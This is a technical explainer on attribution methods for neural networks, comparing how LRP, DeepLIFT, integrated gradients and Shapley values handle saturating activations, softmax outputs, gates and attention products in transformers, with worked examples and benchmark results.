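Ancona and colleagues explain the difference by noting that, when $f(0) = 0$, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is the function's average slope between 0 and $z$. It therefore cannot exceed the steepest slope, and it approaches $f'(0)$ as $z$ shrinks. Tanh meets this condition but sigmoid and softplus do not, which is why epsilon-LRP failed with those two in their Sensitivity-n tests. For a saturated tanh unit, the ratio has an advantage over the gradient. At $z = 4$ it passes back a quarter of the credit, while the gradient passes back almost none.

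GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, are common in language models. *Saturated Non-Monotonic Activation Functions* (2023) writes each as its input $z$ multiplied by a "pass rate" between 0 and 1, which is the sigmoid for SiLU and the cumulative normal distribution for GELU. The ratio of output to input is therefore the pass rate, which never exceeds 1.

The ratio $f(z)/z$ that Arras and colleagues use in language models therefore stays bounded, and *HiLRP* (2026) applies the same rule to GELU in image models. The ratio can still differ from the gradient in sign. GELU is below zero for negative $z$, and at $z = -1$ its gradient is −0.08 while the ratio is 0.16. Gradient-times-input and LRP then give the unit's inputs credit of opposite signs.

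### A saturated output

Classifiers often end in a sigmoid or softmax, so the output itself can saturate. The value that enters this final sigmoid or softmax is called the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output with logit $x_1 + x_2$ and a zero baseline, where the probability is 0.5.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Rescale, probability | Shapley value, probability | Either method, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
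| (100, 0) | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 100, 0 |
| (100, 100) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 100, 100 |
| (100, 10) | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25 | 100, 10 |

The probability is almost exactly 1 in every row. (The 2017 paper mistakenly prints "close to 0" for the case where both inputs are strong.) When the second strong feature appears, the first feature's credit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although its value has not changed. The probability can rise by only 0.5 from the baseline, and efficiency requires the features' credits to sum to the rise. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit, where the first feature's credit is 100 in all three rows.

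The Shapley values halve too, so the halving is not an approximation error. It does cause a problem when comparing attributions across examples, since a feature can look weaker in one example only because more redundant inputs are active. The third row does contain an approximation error, because an input of 10 saturates the sigmoid on its own. Explaining the logit avoids this error by leaving out the last nonlinearity. Hidden units can still saturate, as the ReLU does in the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$.

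### Comparing classes under a softmax

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that raises every class's logit equally has no effect on the prediction. It still gets credit if the attribution target is a single logit.

Shrikumar and colleagues correct this by subtracting a feature's mean contribution over all $n$ classes from its contribution to class $c$:

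$$C'_{c} = C_{c} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{k}.$$

Suppose one feature contributes 5 to the logits of "cat", "dog" and "horse" alike, and another contributes 4, 1 and 1. For "cat", the raw attributions are 5 and 4. Subtracting each feature's mean contribution across the three classes changes them to 0 and 2, which correctly gives the first feature no credit. The 2016 preprint gets the same result by subtracting the mean across classes from the last layer's weights, which doesn't change the softmax output. For exact Shapley values, the subtraction is equivalent to explaining the class's logit minus the average logit.

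Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take the objection further. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting the predictions or the training loss. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own", and recommend judging attributions by the change in probability or accuracy when pixels are removed, rather than the change in a logit. Subtracting the mean across classes cancels the added function, as does taking the difference between two logits. Arras and colleagues explained such a difference in their test on singular and plural verbs, and the DeepLIFT test on erasing digits measured one.

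Explaining the probability also compares classes, but with different weights. The softmax's gradient can be written as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k} p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability, whereas subtracting the mean gives every class the same weight. If a classifier with a thousand classes is torn between two dog breeds, the probability's gradient mostly reflects what separates those two.

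*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same formula for the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a method that locates important regions using a network's convolutional layers. If a region supports both the target class and a likely rival, the two effects partly cancel. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) finds that starting from the softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes. It notes that the work under review measured success only by class probability, a measure likely to favour this contrast.

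The weights in the formula add up to $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. The comparison with likely rivals therefore introduces saturation.

### The case for explaining probabilities or loss

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour the probability. Training minimizes a loss that depends on the correct class's probability alone, when each example has one correct class:

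$$L = -\ln p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -\frac{1}{p_c}\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}.$$

Unlike a single logit's gradient, the probability's gradient thus contains everything needed to tell how a feature affects the loss. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability as a target, though in preliminary tests it rarely gave noticeably different maps. The logarithm still saturates for confident predictions, because its gradient drops the factor $p_c$ but keeps $1 - p_c$, which is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99.

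Experiments have not settled whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas expect methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, to be more robust when they explain probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that such methods did better with logits, and that methods in the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities. Results for methods that use a single gradient varied widely.

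Chen and colleagues favour probabilities because people without technical training find them easier to understand than log-odds, the scale of a logit. In their mortality data, the ranking of features over many people changed with the scale. Under the Rescale rule, switching from logit to probability cannot change the ranking for one person and one baseline, because it multiplies every attribution by the same positive number. But that number varies between people and is small for those whose predictions are saturated.

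Suppose two features contribute 2 and 0 to one person's logit and 8 and 12 to another's, from a baseline logit of 0. On the logit scale, the second feature has the higher average, 6 against 5. On the probability scale, Rescale gives the first person 0.38 and 0, and the second person 0.2 and 0.3, so the first feature has the higher average, 0.29 against 0.15. Each ranking is correct for its own target, logit or probability, so an attribution method has to be compared with Shapley values for the same target.

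Explaining a model's loss helps find out why it makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later ones, where its loss was much higher. Attributions of the model's output looked similar in both periods, but attributions of the loss were much larger in the later period and pointed to blood lead as one source of the higher loss.

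The loss can saturate too, since it cannot fall below zero. This explains why, in the earlier test that switched some weights from kilograms to pounds, the loss attributions did not clearly reveal the error for people who survived. The inflated numbers only made the model's correct prediction more confident.

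## Multiplicative units: gates, attention and products of inputs

An affine layer multiplies activations only by fixed weights, but many networks also multiply activations by each other, for example when a gate scales a signal. Gradient-times-input counts such a product once for each factor, so its attributions can add up to twice the output. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule covers only functions of one input. The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint has a separate rule for products, which gives the exact Shapley values for a single product but wrong values when chained through a product of three factors. Every attention layer in a transformer also multiplies activations by each other, and researchers disagree about how to divide the credit among the factors.

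### Where networks multiply

An LSTM, the recurrent network from the Sensitivity-n tests, stores a memory value $c$ in each unit and updates it after every word:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept. Both gates also depend on the words, and they are sigmoid units, so their values lie between 0 and 1.

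Transformers multiply activations in up to three places. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the layer multiplies the values by these weights. Many recent language models also multiply two sets of activations in their feed-forward layers, where one set acts as a gate on the other.

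### The gradient counts a product twice

The derivative of $uv$ with respect to $u$ is $v$, so gradient-times-input gives $u$ the attribution $uv$. It gives $v$ the same amount, and the total is $2uv$.

The same thing happens when both factors come from one input. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, use an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but gradient-times-input gives

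$$3 \times (4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5) = 360.$$

If multiplying every input by a positive $\alpha$ multiplies a function's output by $\alpha^k$, the gradient-times-input attributions add up to $k$ times the output. A bias-free ReLU network has $k = 1$, so gradient-times-input satisfies efficiency there. A product of two inputs has $k = 2$, so the attributions add up to twice the output.

Normalization layers have the opposite problem. They divide by the standard deviation of their inputs, so doubling all the inputs leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a small stabilizer. So $k = 0$, and the attributions add up to about zero. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this "relevance collapse". Holding the standard deviation constant during the backward pass, as LRP does in transformers, restores $k = 1$.

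### A product rule for DeepLIFT

A product has two inputs and therefore no single secant slope, so an implementation that knows only the Rescale rule leaves the ordinary derivative in place. Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT then loses efficiency, using the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

At $(3, 2)$ with a zero baseline, each ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2, and the product rises from 0 to 4. The pre-activation of the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 2/3. The second has a multiplier of 1. The derivative of the product with respect to either factor is 2, the value of the other factor. The attributions are therefore

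$$a:\ 3 \times \tfrac23 \times 2 = 4, \qquad b:\ 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4,$$

which add up to 8 for an output of 4. Integrated gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which add up correctly.

Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a rule for products in their 2016 preprint. For $y = uv$ with baseline values $u^0$ and $v^0$, they split the change in the output as

$$\Delta y = \Delta u\Bigl(v^0 + \frac{\Delta v}{2}\Bigr) + \Delta v\Bigl(u^0 + \frac{\Delta u}{2}\Bigr).$$

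The multiplier for each factor is the other factor's baseline plus half its change. The preprint calls these "viable choices" because the contributions add up, and does not mention the Shapley value. But they are the exact Shapley values for two players. If $u$ switches on first, $v$ is still at its baseline and the output changes by $\Delta u\,v^0$. If $u$ switches on second, the output changes by $\Delta u\,(v^0 + \Delta v)$. The average is

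$$\tfrac12\bigl[\Delta u\,v^0 + \Delta u\,(v^0 + \Delta v)\bigr] = \Delta u\Bigl(v^0 + \frac{\Delta v}{2}\Bigr),$$

and the same argument with the letters swapped gives the share of $v$.

The rule corrects the attributions in the example. Both factors have a baseline of 0 and a change of 2, so both multipliers are 1. The attribution of $a$ becomes 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and $b$ also gets 2. These are the Shapley values for the whole function, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are on.

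The rule also follows from the earlier result that Rescale is exact for a layer of quadratic units with a linear output. Such a layer can compute a product, since

$$uv = \tfrac14\bigl[(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2\bigr].$$

When both baselines are zero, the rule gives each factor $uv/2$. This special case, called the half rule, can be badly wrong for other baselines. Suppose a shop raises its price from 10 to 12 while its sales rise from 100 to 150 units, so that revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,800. The full rule attributes 2 × (100 + 25) = 250 of the 800 increase to the price and 50 × (10 + 1) = 550 to the sales volume. The half rule would attribute 900 to each, because it assumes that both started at zero.

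### Three factors

The product rule is exact for two factors, but applying it twice does not give the Shapley values for three. Take $abc$ at $(2, 3, 4)$ with a zero baseline. A network can multiply $a$ and $b$ first, or $b$ and $c$ first:

| Method | $a = 2$ | $b = 3$ | $c = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, $(ab)c$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule, $a(bc)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Exact Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
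| Gradient-times-input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In the first network, the half rule splits the 24 equally between $ab$ and $c$, then splits the 12 for $ab$ equally between $a$ and $b$. The second network computes the same function but gives different attributions, so the half rule is not implementation invariant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to prove that a recent version of LRP has the same defect.

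The output stays at 0 until the last of the three inputs switches on. Each input is last in a third of the orders, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. Chaining treats $ab$ as one player, so $c$ is last in half the orders and gets half the credit. RevealCancel makes the same kind of error when it groups positive inputs.

Treating the whole product as a single component would fix this example by giving each factor a third of the credit. Chained splits get further from the Shapley values as the product gets longer. With ten factors multiplied one after another, the last one gets half the credit and the first two get 1/512 each, although each factor's Shapley value is one tenth of the total.

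LSTMs contain products this long because what a word adds to the memory is multiplied by a forget gate at every later word. If half the credit went to the gate at each step, a word ten steps back would keep less than a thousandth of it.

### All the credit to the signal

One solution, the signal-take-all rule, gives all the credit for a product to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues trace it to earlier work that extended LRP to recurrent networks.

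The argument for giving the gate no credit is that it has already had its effect in the forward pass, by setting how much of the signal gets through. Treating the gate's value as a fixed weight makes the memory update linear, and the credit for an old word no longer halves at each step. However, a word then gets no credit for opening or closing a gate, so if "not" reverses the meaning of "good" by closing a gate, its credit leaves out that effect.

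The product rule makes it possible to compare these choices, because each one amounts to an assumption about the gate's baseline. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 10 and passes through a gate with a value of 0.9, so that the output rises from 0 to 9:

| Gate's baseline | Credit to signal | Credit to gate | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | half rule |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | neither |
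| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | signal-take-all |

Each of the three rows gives the exact Shapley values for its baseline. The middle row applies to a sigmoid gate with no bias and an all-zero baseline input. DeepLIFT gets the gate's baseline value by running the network on the baseline input, whereas LRP's designers have to choose a rule in advance.

### Attention weights as constants

CP-LRP, which Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. This makes the layer linear in the values, so the values get all the credit and the queries and keys get none. Arras and colleagues note that this is the same signal-take-all rule, with the attention weight as the gate.

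Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explain the reason for holding the attention weights constant. An attention layer's output depends on its input directly, through the values, and indirectly, through the weights. When these two influences are correlated, the credit may no longer add up to the output. Holding the weights constant removes the second influence.

It also removes part of what the model did. Attention weights determine which tokens the model reads from, and a token can matter because its key attracted attention as well as because of its value. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues made this objection in 2024 and proposed AttnLRP, which applies the half rule to both products in attention. Half the credit for the output goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The credit for the weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the scores, and AttnLRP uses gradient-times-input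 for that step. If $z_i$ is a score, $A_i$ its attention weight and $R_{A_i}$ the credit for that weight, the score receives

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Bigr).$$

Another half rule divides the score's credit between query and key.

The softmax step does not preserve total relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax gives positive weights even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. Their single-pass version of AttnLRP relies on a proof that halving the gradient at a product splits relevance equally between the two factors.

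### One attention head with numbers

The rules can be compared on a single query that attends to two positions. Let the values be 4 and 0 and the scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. At a baseline where all scores and values are zero, both weights are 0.5 and the output is 0. Only the first position's value and score change, so they are the only two players:

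| Method | Value | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | 0.82 | 3.82 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.91 |
| DeepLIFT with the product rule | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

With only the value switched on, the output is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and with only the score switched on it is 0. The value therefore adds 2 or 3, depending on the order, and the score adds 0 or 1. DeepLIFT gets the same numbers because it accounts for the attention weight starting at 0.5.

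CP-LRP comes closer than AttnLRP here because the score changed the weight only moderately. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 positions, the first has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0, and the first position's score raises its weight from 0.001 to 0.99. The Shapley values are then about 0.50 for the value and 0.49 for the score. CP-LRP assigns 0.99 to the value and 0 to the score. AttnLRP assigns 0.495 to the value but only 0.06 to the score, because the softmax is saturated and its near-zero gradient removes most of the half assigned to the attention weight.

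So which rule is closer to the Shapley value depends on how far attention moves from its baseline, and neither is close in both cases. Results on real models also vary. In the test of finding a verb's subject, Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP beat LRP with constant attention weights on BERT-base (78% to 69%), as it had on Llama-3.2-1B. Constant weights did better on GPT2-small (74% to 71%) and on the larger GPT2-XL. They could not explain why the model families differed.

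### Comparisons with leave-one-out

In October 2025, You and colleagues tested both rules against leave-one-out scores, which come from removing one feature at a time, as in Occlusion-1.

In their first experiment, they turned the three-factor example into two small attention networks without a softmax. One computed $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values. The networks shared their weights and so computed the same function, which classified shrunken handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores.

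The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). The researchers also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. The removal score below is the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
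|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. attribute the gap on SST to AttnLRP's softmax step and give two reasons. First, the softmax still assigns equal weights when all the scores are equal, and LRP counts this default as evidence from the input. Second, when several scores are large but similar, the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing one of them.

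To locate the problem, they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax step does the most damage in the middle and later layers. Their IMDB results support this less well. The highest correlation on IMDB, 0.30, came from switching the first seven to nine layers, and switching only the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20.

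These results measure agreement with leave-one-out scores, so they do not show which rule is closer to the Shapley value. For $abc$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, every leave-one-out score is 24, because removing any factor makes the output zero. Gradient-times-input gives exactly the same scores, even though they sum to three times the output. Leave-one-out also gives redundant inputs no credit, as in the earlier saturation example.

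Comparing against leave-one-out also favours CP-LRP to some extent, because within one attention layer, CP-LRP's attribution for a value is exactly the drop in the output when that value alone is set to zero and the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out did worse than both LRP variants in the removal tests, by a wide margin on IMDB, because it does not account for the effect of removing several tokens together.

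You et al. suggest an untested remedy, which is to treat larger blocks of attention as single components. For a product of three factors, this would give each factor a third of the credit. They also list as a limitation that they tested only one toy example, BERT and a simple linear attention network.

### Attributing outputs to parts of a language model

Researchers use the same product rules to find which internal components of a language model matter for a task. The standard test, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt and measures the change in the output. This is leave-one-out attribution applied to components, with the second prompt as the baseline. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation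 by a gradient.

RelP replaces that gradient with the corresponding LRP factor. It holds attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, but uses the half rule for gates in feed-forward layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must identify which of two people receives an object. For feed-forward layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

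GPT-2's feed-forward layers have no gates, so that number is not evidence for the half rule. The improvement must come from RelP's other changes, which hold the attention weights and the standard deviations constant and replace the slopes of activation functions. In a second test, on circuits for subject-verb agreement, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps but needed only one backward pass.

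Edin and colleagues instead propagate credit through the attention weights. Their method, GIM, halves the gradient at all three kinds of product in a transformer and holds the standard deviation in normalization layers constant. It also addresses what they call attention self-repair, which is the problem of two redundant inputs inside a softmax. Suppose a query gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the score of either of the first two positions shifts attention to the other and leaves the output at 1, so the output changes only if both are suppressed.

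The gradient vanishes here for the same reason. If $g_k$ is the derivative of the output with respect to attention weight $A_k$, the derivative with respect to score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = A_j\sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

When the positions that receive attention carry the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero. GIM therefore recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the weights so that positions with different values count too. Self-repair occurred in every input examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

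The halving mattered much more than the temperature change. The score is how far a model's prediction fell when the tokens that GIM ranked highest were removed. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, it was 0.59 with the full method, 0.53 without the temperature change and 0.09 without the halving. For Llama-3.2 1B, the three scores were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.45.

### When halving is exact

Edin and colleagues call their halving an oversimplification. A query is the sum of contributions from many components, and they consider dividing by 2 too coarse when a component contributes to the query but not to the key.

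By the Shapley standard, this objection doesn't hold when the baselines are zero. Let component $i$ add $q_i$ to the query and $k_i$ to the key, so that the score is

$$QK = \Bigl(\sum_i q_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j k_j\Bigr) = \sum_{i,j} q_i k_j.$$

The Shapley value gives component $i$ the whole of its own term, $q_ik_i$, and half of every term it shares with another component. Its total is

$$\tfrac12\,(q_i K + k_i Q),$$

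which is exactly half of gradient-times-input. For example, if one component supplies the whole query of 12 and another the whole key of 15, each has a Shapley value of 90, and halving the gradient gives 90. Removing either component alone lowers the score by 180, so the halving is too coarse only for someone who wants to predict that effect.

A nonzero baseline causes a more serious error. Suppose the key is 15 in both prompts and the query rises from 10 to 12. The score rises by 30, entirely because of the query. The halved gradient gives the query 2 × 15/2 = 15 and the key nothing, so half of the change is not attributed to either input. DeepLIFT's product rule gives the query the correct 30. This error can occur in GIM when it scores connections inside a model, because it compares two prompts and neither has its activations set to zero. It can also occur in RelP at feed-forward gates.

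### The half rule on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests rankings of components by keeping only the highest-ranked ones and replacing the activations of the rest with those from a second prompt. Its main score, CPR, averages how much of the original behaviour remains as the set of kept components grows. Random rankings score about 0.27. CPR can exceed 1 because leaving out components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer can make that preference stronger than in the full model.

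For connections between components, Edin and colleagues report an average of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for the plain gradient. On the benchmark's second measure, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared more of the rules, this time for whole components, so the scores are on a different footing from those for connections. These are their averages over 12 combinations of model and task in the validation data:

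| Method | Treatment of attention | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | ordinary gradient | 0.46 |
| RelP+Shapley | half rule, softmax credit shared by attention weight | 0.56 |
| RelP | weights held constant | 0.72 |
| RelP+QK | ordinary gradient | 0.85 |
| GIM | half rule, softmax at a higher temperature | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | half rule, ordinary softmax gradient | 1.32 |

RelP+QK and AttnLRP differ only in the halving at the two attention products, so the rise in the average score from 0.85 to 1.32 directly tests the half rule. The gain was uneven. On the task of identifying who receives an object, Qwen2.5 0.5B's score rose from 0.25 to 1.35, while GPT-2's stayed at about 1.4. GIM's higher temperature did not raise the average further.

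The method the paper is named after scored 2.06. It learns a ranking by gradient descent on an objective close to what the benchmark measures, so it has an advantage over rules fixed in advance.

Methods that pass credit through the attention weights score higher on the benchmark, while You and colleagues found that holding the weights constant agreed better with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out removes a single token, whereas the benchmark removes many components together and gives higher scores to methods that account for their joint effects. A Shapley value averages over both kinds of removal, but neither study computed Shapley values.

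Despite the name "RelP+Shapley", Arora and colleagues give no derivation of the rule from the Shapley value. They introduce it as a softmax rule that conserves relevance and divides credit in proportion to the attention weights. In the two-position example, 1.5 units of credit reach the attention weights. The rule would assign 1.125 to the first score and 0.375 to the second, although the second score is 0 at both the baseline and the example and so has a Shapley value of zero. The printed formula also divides by the score, which is undefined for the second score and could produce very large numbers when a score is close to zero. The rule's low CPR of 0.56 therefore doesn't show how exact Shapley values would perform.
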